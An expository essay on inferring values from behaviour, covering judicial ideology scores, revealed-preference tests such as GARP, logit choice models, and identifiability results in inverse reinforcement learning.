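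Common-space scores are more detailed than the party of the appointing president, but Fischman and Law (2009) found in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* that they predicted votes only slightly better. The two measures also gave almost identical estimates of how much ideology affects votes. A third method, which used the judges' past votes, predicted better and gave a much larger estimate. One plausible reason is that politicians' scores measure a judge's own views imprecisely, which makes any real effect look smaller. But past votes also reflect a judge's legal philosophy, so the larger effect may not be entirely political.

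A judge's party also differs from their ideology. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed people a welfare proposal with either generous or limited benefits, and told them that nearly all Democrats or nearly all Republicans in Congress supported it. The party label affected people's opinions more than the level of benefits did. If judges respond the same way, a judge who seems to favour a policy may be favouring the party behind it, and would change sides if the party did.

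Bonica and Sen (2021), in *Estimating Judicial Ideology*, reviewed measures for courts from the Supreme Court down to the lowest state courts. They found a substantial gap between federal judges appointed by Republican presidents and those appointed by Democrats. The gap had widened, mostly because Republican appointees had moved to the right. If a measure bases judges' scores on the politicians behind their appointments, a shift like this could reflect a change in those politicians as well as in the judges.

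### What the scale measures

In *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (2007), the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth objected to treating Martin–Quinn scores as a measure of policy views. He pointed out that the model uses only votes to affirm or reverse, not what those votes did. In his view, nothing in the model itself links its scale to a range of real policies, and any link is "a matter of guesswork".

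His objection matters most when people compare scores from different years. Suppose the Court starts hearing harder claims from criminal defendants because it has already accepted the easier ones. A justice whose views have not changed might now vote for defendants less often. The model can attribute some of this drop to the new cases, through α and β, but it has no independent measure of how hard the claims are. It can compare the old and new terms only through justices who served in both, and their views may have changed too.

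In *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, Ho and Quinn (2010) replied to sceptics by claiming less for the scores, which Quinn had helped invent. They argued that the scores usefully summarise differences in voting even if the theory of outcomes on a line is wrong. They wrote that the familiar left-to-right order need not reflect "pure policy preferences untethered from law" and may reflect legal philosophy as much as ideology. They also warned against comparing scores across distant periods and against treating the gaps between scores as exact quantities. A justice with a score of 4 is not twice as conservative as one with a score of 2, because the zero point is arbitrary.

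Martin and Quinn had acknowledged much of this in a footnote to their original article. Their model assumes that justices vote without regard to what anyone else will do. If the attitudinal model is right, they wrote, the estimates could be the justices' true positions. If justices vote strategically, the same estimates are revealed preferences, which may shift when colleagues or circumstances change.

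On the California Supreme Court, the main voting pattern in the first half of the twentieth century did not match the justices' political reputations. It began to match them only around the middle of the century, as voting in criminal and tort cases changed. An analyst who built a scale from the earlier votes would have been wrong to label its ends liberal and conservative.

For the modern US Supreme Court, the political labels have better support. Martin and Quinn's fixed scores correlated at 0.86 with how often justices voted in a liberal direction in civil rights cases, as coded by researchers who read each case. Outside evidence like this can supply the labels, though Farnsworth is right that the model cannot. That evidence still cannot show whether a justice wants conservative results or reads the law by a method that tends to produce them. Fischman and Law observe that scholars do not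 agree on what "judicial ideology" means, so two of them can accept the same scores and disagree about whether the scores measure it.

A single line also hides combinations of views. Suppose one justice is moderate on every issue, while another is very liberal on free speech and very conservative on crime. Both may end up near the middle, though the difference would matter to a lawyer with a free speech case. Martin and Quinn found that one dimension accounted for about 93% of cases from 1981 to 1985, but earlier researchers had found two or three dimensions in other periods. Adding dimensions creates another difficulty. As Lauderdale and Clark (2014) argue, the pattern of votes in a case usually can't show which issue divided the justices, so someone has to read the case to find out.

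### Reading the cases as well as the votes

Vote-based scales are harder to build for the US Courts of Appeals, which usually decide cases in panels of three. Two judges from different circuits may never hear a case together, so their votes are hard to compare. Researchers can instead record what each decision did and who made it. Until recently, they relied mainly on a collection of about 23,000 hand-coded decisions, roughly 5% of those published.

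Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, used a language model to analyze all roughly 440,000 opinions that these courts published from 1892 to 2025. The work took about a week and cost about $3,000. The model gave inconsistent answers when asked directly whether a decision was liberal. For example, if an environmental group challenges a government regulation and loses, the result is liberal because the regulation survives but conservative because the group lost.

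The researchers solved this by having the model extract facts and using fixed rules to assign the label. The model identifies the subject of the case, the party whose interest matters under the rules, whether that party brought the appeal, and what the court did. If a taxpayer appeals and the court reverses, the taxpayer has won, and the rules count a taxpayer's win in a federal tax case as conservative. The researchers kept the words "liberal" and "conservative" out of the instructions because, in their tests, the model's learned associations with those words sometimes overrode the rules.

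The researchers compared the results with the hand-coded decisions and counted every disagreement as the model's error. The model identified the winning side correctly in 93% of cases and the broad subject in 90%, and the rules then gave the same political direction as the human coders in about 82%. Agreement on direction was 93% in criminal cases, where the rule is just that a win for the defendant is liberal, but only 67% in labour cases. If two judges hear different mixes of cases, their records may therefore contain different rates of coding errors, which someone comparing them could mistake for a difference between the judges.

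## Testing choices for consistent preferences

An ideal-point model will produce a score even for a justice who votes at random. Before making such an estimate, economists can test whether any stable set of preferences could have produced a series of choices. The test works best where the options and their costs vary, as they do in budgets.

The idea dates from 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy. Economists had usually explained purchases by utility, a measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, but nobody can observe utility directly. According to Alan Isaac's lecture notes, Samuelson hoped to rid the theory of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". By 1947 he accepted that the two approaches could complement each other.

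### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose an official divides a budget of 10 between clinics and libraries each year, and can buy fractions of a unit. In the first year, a unit of clinics costs 1 and a unit of libraries costs 2. The official buys 2 units of clinics and 4 of libraries, written (2, 4). The next year the prices are swapped, and the official buys (4, 2).

| Year | Prices | Choice | Cost of the choice | Cost of the other year's choice |
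|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Second | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In the first year the official could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on another unit of libraries, making (4, 3). If the official always prefers more to less, (4, 3) is better than (4, 2), and the official chose (2, 4) over (4, 3). So (2, 4) must rank strictly above (4, 2). By the same argument, the second year's choice means (4, 2) must rank strictly above (2, 4), and no stable preference can include both rankings.

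With more choices, a contradiction may run through several steps. Someone might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of every length. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it with two relations. Write x R y if someone chose x when y cost no more, and x P y if y cost strictly less. The choices satisfy GARP if they contain no sequence in which

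x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ and xᴷ P x¹

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some strictly increasing utility function gives each chosen bundle at least as high a score as any other bundle the person could afford. If such a function exists, GARP must hold, because a cycle of the kind GARP rules out would require a bundle to score higher than itself. More surprisingly, the absence of such cycles guarantees that a suitable function exists. Without the requirement that the function be strictly increasing, every set of choices would pass, because a person indifferent between all bundles might choose anything.

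If the official had bought (4, 3) in the first year and (3, 4) in the second, the choices would be consistent. Each would have cost 11 at the other year's prices, so the official never turned one down for the other. With c for clinics and l for libraries, one utility function that fits is

U(c, l) = the smaller of c + 2l and 2c + l

In the first year, c + 2l is the amount spent, so no bundle the official could afford scores above 10, and (4, 3) scores exactly 10. The same reasoning works for (3, 4) in the second year. This function ranks the two bundles equally, but of the other functions that fit the record equally well, some rank (4, 3) higher and some rank (3, 4) higher.

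Consistent choices can nevertheless support a forecast. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to test choices, recover preferences and predict demand without assuming any formula for utility. Suppose that in the third year both prices are 1 and the budget is 7, just enough for either earlier bundle. In the first year, the official chose (4, 3) even though (5, 2) would have cost only 9. Buying (5, 2) now would contradict that choice, because (4, 3) is affordable again. Similar reasoning rules out any purchase with more than 4 units of clinics or fewer than 3. If the official spends the whole budget and the preferences stay the same, the forecast is between 3 and 4 units of each, whichever utility function is correct.

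### Choices also depend on beliefs

Passing the test does not make a choice sensible. Dziewulski and colleagues' survey gives an example that amounts to a bet on a fair coin. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1. Someone with 2 to spend buys a heads ticket, though the same money would buy two tails tickets. This choice looks perverse, but it satisfies GARP because a single choice can't form a cycle.

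The purchase makes sense if the buyer thinks heads is three times as likely as tails. An observer who doesn't know what the buyer believes cannot tell a mistaken belief from a strange preference. The American philosopher Daniel Hausman made this a central objection to revealed preference. He argued that people choose between options as they believe them to be, so a choice is evidence about preferences only when combined with some assumption about beliefs. He also pointed out that when several people's actions jointly determine an outcome, none of them chooses the outcome. A Supreme Court justice, for example, chooses only a vote.

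In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave economists a partial answer by showing that choices between bets can reveal beliefs as well as preferences. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference assumes that the money is worth the same to them in either case, but a farmer might need it more in a drought. The method also requires someone to offer the bets, which an observer of a court or a ministry can rarely do.

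### How serious a contradiction is

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and real people often fail over small amounts. Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index (the efficiency index) measures how far the choices are from passing. It relaxes the test by counting a chosen bundle as preferred to a rejected one only if the rejected one cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the choices pass.

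The official who chose (2, 4) and (4, 2) spent 10 each year and rejected a bundle costing 8. At e = 0.9 the cut-off is 9. Both rejected bundles cost less than that, so the choices still contradict each other. At e = 0.8 the cut-off is 8. Neither rejected bundle costs less than that, so the cycle no longer has a strict step. The strict step returns at any higher value of e, so the index is 0.8.

A score of 0.8 shows that some utility function exists under which the official could never have done better with less than 80% of what they spent. It doesn't show that they wasted 20% of the budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the person could have reached for less, and choices that violate GARP fit no stable goal. Buying each bundle in the other year would have saved the official 20%, but Echenique constructs another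 pair of choices with the same score where that swap would save 35%.

The index also poorly reflects how often someone is inconsistent. Echenique imagines two people who each have two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, because one serious contradiction lowers the index as much as many contradictions of the same size. This matters when several people have held the office that produced a record. If two officials with different preferences alternated, their joint record might fail the consistency test badly even though each official's own choices would pass.

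### How much a pass is worth

A person who chose at random might also satisfy GARP. To check how likely that is, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 simulating people who pick random points on each budget line. The test's power is the share of these simulated people who violate GARP.

With the official's two budgets, the test has little power to detect random choice. A first-year choice is affordable in the second year only if it contains at most 3⅓ units of clinics, which is true of a third of the budget line. By symmetry, a third of the second-year choices are affordable in the first year. The choices contradict each other only when both conditions hold, so a random chooser fails with probability 1/9 and passes with probability 8/9. By Bayes' rule, even if people with stable preferences always pass, a pass multiplies the odds of stable preferences against random choice by only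 9/8.

More budgets make the test harder to pass by luck. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, compare the power of several earlier experiments. One with three goods and seven budgets had a power of 49%. Another, by Aurelio Mattei, used eight goods and 20 budgets and had a power of 99%. Between 30% and 50% of Mattei's participants violated GARP, far fewer than if they had chosen at random.

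Adding more goods has the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, if the number of choices is fixed and prices vary enough, the share of possible behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. In their illustration with two budgets, 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. People violate GARP only if they at some point spend heavily on goods that are relatively expensive at the time, as the official did. Random spending across many goods rarely favours the expensive ones that heavily, just as 100 coin tosses rarely produce 80 heads. A finance ministry that divides its money among 50 programmes could therefore pass several years running without giving much evidence of stable priorities.

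Comparing how consistent people are requires care, because the test can be harder for some than for others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) uses shopping records in which each household faced its own set of budgets. A household may look more consistent than another only because its budgets left fewer ways for its choices to conflict.

Random choice is also a weak rival to rule out. An official who always spends half the money on each programme, without considering what either achieves, will never violate GARP. In the example this official would buy (5, 2.5) and then (2.5, 5), and either bundle would have cost 12.5 in the other year. The rule could express a considered view that both programmes matter equally, or it could be a way to avoid thinking about them. (Researchers now run similar tests on language models, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes GARP as a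 way to evaluate them without an answer key.)

### Putting a price on generosity

Andreoni and Miller used the method to study how people weigh someone else's interests against their own. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. Each made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session. A token might be worth one point if kept and two if given away, or the reverse, and each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters then chose one decision at random and paid both people accordingly, so any decision could determine the payment.

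The price of giving is how many points a person gives up for each point the other person gains. It ranged from 1/3 to 3 in the first eight decisions and from 1/4 to 4 in the full set of eleven. People gave more when the price was lower. Out of 60 tokens, they gave away an average of 12.7 when the price was 2, 14.6 when it was 1 and 19.4 when it was 1/2.

Of the 176 students, 158 (90%) satisfied GARP exactly. For 14 of the remaining 18, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Andreoni and Miller count over 98% of the students as consistent because only three scored below 0.95 on the efficiency index, a cut-off that Varian had suggested, though they acknowledge that the index has no natural cut-off. The result is still informative because 78% of simulated random choosers violated GARP with the eight budgets and 95% did with the eleven.

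A student could choose consistently with any mixture of selfishness and generosity, so Andreoni and Miller next looked for common patterns in the students' choices. Three simple patterns fitted 43% of the students exactly, and the researchers assigned everyone else to the nearest pattern.

| Pattern | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 40 | 83 |
| Makes the two payoffs equal | 25 | 53.5 |
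| Gives each token to whoever gains more from it | 11 | 39.5 |

(The halves come from one student whose choices were equally close to two patterns.)

These patterns would have been hard to separate if the price of giving had always been 1, as in most earlier experiments of this kind. Eleven students consistently gave tokens to whoever would gain more from them. At a price of 1, where both people would gain the same, six of the eleven kept everything and three split the tokens evenly. An observer who saw only those choices would have wrongly called the six selfish and the three fair-minded.

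For students who fitted no pattern exactly, Andreoni and Miller estimated a utility function in which s is the student's own payoff and o is the other person's:

U = (a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures how much the student favours their own payoff, and ρ (rho) measures how readily they trade one payoff for the other. At ρ = 1, the student's choice depends only on the weighted total, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it comes to depend only on the smaller payoff. Students who were nearly selfish had a = 0.76 and ρ = 0.62, while those who nearly equalised payoffs had a = 0.65 and ρ = −0.35.

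They then used the estimated preferences to predict behaviour in another experiment, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They predicted that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate, and about 20% had. This is encouraging, but the range is wide, and the researchers say that such comparisons do not prove their account.

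### Reasons and menus

Someone who splits money equally with a stranger might care about the stranger, believe fairness requires it, or want to look decent. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone cannot distinguish these motives. He was especially interested in commitment, in which people do what they think they should even though they expect to be worse off. An economist who treats every choice as revealing what is best for the chooser rules out commitment.

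Other experiments suggest that some of the giving came from a wish to look good. When the price was 1, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away about 23% of the money. In two experiments that concealed people's choices even from the experimenter, average giving was 9% and 15%. Although the comparison is between different groups of people, it gives an observer reason to doubt that preferences measured in one setting will carry over to another.

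Sen also showed that reasonable people can violate consistency conditions. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagined a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but takes one when there are two. An observer who recorded only "apple" or "nothing" would see contradictory preferences, although the guest followed the same rule of manners both times.

Economists usually reply that the observer has described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and the contradiction disappears once the record distinguishes them. Andreoni and Miller allow for this by letting preferences depend on features of the situation, such as anonymity or how the experimenter words the choice. But if an observer may redescribe an option whenever two choices conflict, no record can fail the test. The test is informative only if the observer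 decides beforehand which differences between situations count, and Sen argued that this decision requires some idea of the chooser's reasons.

### Choices with mistakes

GARP treats one slip as a violation, yet people who face the same choice repeatedly don't always choose the same way. The logit choice rule, which the American economist Daniel McFadden developed for studying such choices, gives a probability for each option instead. If A and B have values v_A and v_B, the probability of choosing A is

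P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(v_A − v_B)))

Here e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the person's precision. At λ = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as λ grows they become nearly certain to choose the more valuable one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) derives the rule by assuming that each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule.

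Suppose the official faces the same choice between a clinic and a library many times and picks the clinic 73% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

λ(v_A − v_B) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

The choices fix this product and nothing more. An official with a precision of 1 and a value difference of 1 would choose the clinic 73% of the time, and so would one with a precision of 10 and a value difference of 0.1. The first cares ten times as much about the clinic but chooses more carelessly. The scale of Martin and Quinn's judicial scores is arbitrary for the same reason. (The no-free-lunch theorem extends the problem to decision-makers whose mistakes may follow any pattern at all.)

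If precision stays the same, an observer can still compare value differences and make predictions. Suppose the official also chooses the library over a swimming pool 88% of the time. The product for that pair is about 2, so the gap between library and pool is twice the gap between clinic and library. Adding the two products gives 3, which implies that the official will choose the clinic over the pool 95% of the time. But the ambiguity matters when precision changes. If the official gets a larger staff and more time to decide, the observer needs to know whether that will double the precision or leave it unchanged.

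The rule can also go wrong when the set of options changes, because it keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is available. Suppose someone proposes a second clinic, identical to the first, and the official can still fund only one project. The logit rule predicts that the official will choose each clinic 42% of the time and the library only 16%, down from 27%. But an official choosing mainly between health and books would have no reason to fund the library less often just because someone proposed a second clinic.

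Many mistakes are also not random. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues argued that choices are especially likely to be a poor guide to people's interests when people accept a default, face complicated options, have little experience, respond to marketing, or weigh the present against the future. For example, workers join pension schemes far more often when their employer enrols them automatically, even though they can leave. Applying the logit rule would mean attributing the difference to a change in how much they value a pension, which is hard to believe.

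In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied to this kind of criticism that economists use "preference" to summarise and predict choices, and make no claim about what goes on in anyone's mind or what would make them happy. This is a fair defence of using preferences to forecast choices, but an observer who relies on it can no longer say that the official's budgets show what the official cares about.

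In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a compromise: rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the default or the wording. This rule still uses choices as evidence but discards comparisons that depend on how the options are presented. As a result, it leaves options unranked in the cases where observers most want an answer. For example, if a worker stays in a pension scheme when enrolled automatically but stays out when joining requires a form, the rule can't rank being in the scheme against being out of it.

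## Why one record fits several sets of values

Random mistakes, of the kind the logit rule describes, are the easy case. People also make mistakes that follow a pattern, and an observer who doesn't know the pattern has to work out from one set of choices both what the decision-maker wants and how well it pursues that. Machine-learning researchers have proved several results about how much an observer can learn about either from a record, and these results apply to people as well as machines.

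### Finding the goal behind behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The scores are easy to choose for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but hard to choose for a robot that scrambles eggs. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

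*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used the method to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%. The project only needed a reward function that produced good routes, which isn't enough for an observer who wants to know what the travellers actually care about.

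In the standard setting, the agent is always in one of several states and chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the agent's action in every state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

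Now suppose the reward is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns exactly zero, no policy beats any other, and whatever the agent did was optimal. Ng and Russell proved a theorem that shows how many other answers there are. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the observed policy afterwards. A reward function fits the policy if and only if

Q(s, observed action) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

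Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards, so a region of rewards, not just a single one, usually satisfies all of them. The zero reward is always in this region, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0.

An observer can exclude the zero reward, but the rest of the region remains. Some differences between the remaining rewards are harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, much as counting in cents instead of dollars changes nothing. Other differences matter. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square X. Perhaps only X is rewarding, or perhaps another square, Y, is also worth something and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip.

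If the agent chooses with some randomness, the zero reward no longer fits everything, since an agent with nothing to gain would choose entirely at random. But a different ambiguity remains. Imagine a reward function that pays 90 for entering a room and takes back 100 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 90 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel and the agent behaves as if neither existed. In general, an observer can pick any number Φ(s) (phi) for each state s and replace the reward R with

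R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

without changing the behaviour. Researchers call this potential shaping. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the ambiguity remains however rich the data, if the data come from a single environment and the observer assumes nothing further about the reward.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the observer has known whether the agent chooses perfectly or with random noise of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π when p(R) = π.

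They also gave the observer a great advantage by supposing that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Even then, the following theorem holds:

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function paired with p then fits the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch theorem, a name for results showing that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions.

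Take an official who always funds clinics ahead of libraries.

| Planner | Reward | Funding a clinic is then |
|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes the action with the highest reward | Clinics are good | a success |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | Clinics are bad | a failure |
| Hard-coded: funds clinics whatever the reward | Nothing matters | a habit |

All three accounts predict the same choice in every situation, so any of them will do for forecasting the official's budgets. But someone who wants to help the official needs to know which account is true, because another clinic would please the competent official, upset the perverse one and leave the hard-coded one indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the official's behaviour makes the result at least half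 as bad as the worst possible one.

Few people would take the perverse official seriously, but the same ambiguity arises between explanations that are both believable, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the tens. Calling is rational under either explanation, even though the two give Alice opposite aims and opposite beliefs about Bob's cards.

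### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that an observer can't identify an official's values this way, even though a perverse official sounds like a more complicated idea than a competent one. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of.

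The argument starts from any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour π. Applying p to R produces π, so a program that describes the pair needs only a short extra instruction to describe the behaviour:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

A program that describes the behaviour can also be turned into a pair with very little work. One way is to hard-code π in the planner and set the reward to zero. Another is to give a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. For each of these artificial pairs,

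K(artificial pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, the two inequalities imply that an artificial pair is at most slightly more complex than any other pair that fits, including the simplest. The preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude it.

The perverse explanation remains possible for a similar reason. Let the planner −p do with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add almost no complexity. Even if an observer had found a sensible account of what a person wants, simplicity would give no real reason to prefer it to its exact opposite.

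The proof makes the mild assumption that operations such as "take the maximum" and "change the sign" are short in the programming language used, as they are in ordinary languages. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true planner and reward, which would make the true pair the simplest, but an observer would need some reason to choose that language. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the hard-coded planner was still simple by that measure.

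They also conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is substantially more complex than the artificial ones, so favoring simplicity would count against it. A sensible account is more complex because it has to say which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of their preferences would have to say how much of each offer came from this effect, which the offers don't show. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of opposites is enough to make the case against relying on simplicity without it.

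### What new situations can add

Amin and Singh offer a more hopeful result for agents that choose perfectly. They separate representational ambiguity, which covers the choice of units and the zero reward and remains no matter how much evidence is collected, from experimental ambiguity. The second kind arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few environments, so observing it in new ones can help remove the ambiguity.

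In the maze, the observer can move the walls. Suppose the agent goes to Y when Y is 4 steps away and X is 11, and stays there. Then Y must be rewarding, and the observer can say roughly how rewarding, because the choice implies

γ⁴ × R(Y) ≥ γ¹¹ × R(X)

With a discount factor of 0.8, Y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of what X is worth.

An experimenter who could build any environment could recover every reward to any precision. The experimenter would first offer the agent pairs of states to find the best and worst, then offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, that state is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. One environment can test many states at once, so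 doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of experiments.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. After 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error was about 0.27. When the mazes were picked at random, it was 0.97 or more.

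An observer of a court cannot rebuild a judge's environment or offer the judge gambles between rulings, so the observer has to use whatever variation the historical record contains. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when such variation is enough for two agents who share a reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. It gives a condition, which a computer can check, for exactly when the two agents' behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant.

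The condition always fails if some part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does. A flood-defence official may love rain or hate it, but none of the official's decisions affect the weather, so an observer can't tell which from those decisions, however many environments they cover. Such values often don't matter for forecasting, and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can predict behaviour in a third environment without knowing the exact rewards.

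None of this solves the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. With a perverse agent, Amin and Singh's procedure would run normally but return the agent's rewards reversed, with the worst state labelled best. Observing an agent in more environments can help distinguish its possible goals, but only if the observer already knows how the agent plans.

### Assumptions from outside the record

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. If observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce that agreement, people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what sensible behaviour looks like. An observer has to get these assumptions from somewhere other than the record of decisions, and the inferred values are only as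 reliable as the assumptions.

Some assumptions about what people value are very safe. Drivers don't want to hit obstacles, so researchers have used driving data to estimate people's skill. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses using cases where people's goals are known to learn how they turn goals into behaviour. An observer could try something similar with judges by asking them to apply a prescribed rule to invented cases. Their errors would measure carelessness separately from values, but only if they took as much care over the exercise as over a real judgment, which is doubtful.

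Since any model of how people choose will be somewhat wrong, an observer needs to know how wrong it can safely be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define this precisely. Let f be the observer's model, which turns a reward function into behaviour, and let g be the process that really produces the behaviour. The model is ε-robust (epsilon-robust) to g if, with some technical conditions,

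f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε

Here R₂ is the true reward function and R₁ is one the observer might infer. Their preferred measure of the distance between the two runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only when both rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a companion paper, finds that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that small mistakes about the discount factor, or about what the agent's actions lead to, can be disastrous. Potential shaping helps to explain why. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.95 will treat a reward function that gives 95 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 on the next step as equivalent to one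 that does neither. If the true factor is 0.9, the later penalty counts for only 90, so entering the room gains 5. Multiplying both amounts by a million makes no difference to the observer, but an agent with the true discount factor would then care about almost nothing except that room.

This is a worst case, and a particular inference may be much better, especially if the observer has good reason to exclude such extreme reward functions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human choice could cause large errors but that more accurate models reduced them. So improving the model is worthwhile, though an observer can't assume that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values.

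A judge's equivalent of a discount factor is how far ahead the judge looks. A justice who joins a series of narrow rulings may be a moderate, or may be patiently preparing to overturn a precedent in ten years. An observer who assumes justices care only about the case in front of them will mistake the patient justice for a moderate.

### Agreeing on the record and disagreeing afterwards

The competent and perverse officials behave alike in every situation. But most rival explanations that an observer takes seriously agree only on the situations in the record, and a new situation can separate them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct an example in which even the agent's goal is known.

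A medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how each treatment turns out for its current patients, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. The observer has the same figures. The AI then gets new patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs the AI might hold, both of which fit everything in the record.

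| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the record, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under beliefs A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under beliefs B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with beliefs A will choose treatment 1, and one with beliefs B will choose treatment 0. The beliefs differ over what would happen to patients with poor blood pressure if a drug improved it. The record contains no such patients, so more data of the same kind would not resolve the difference.

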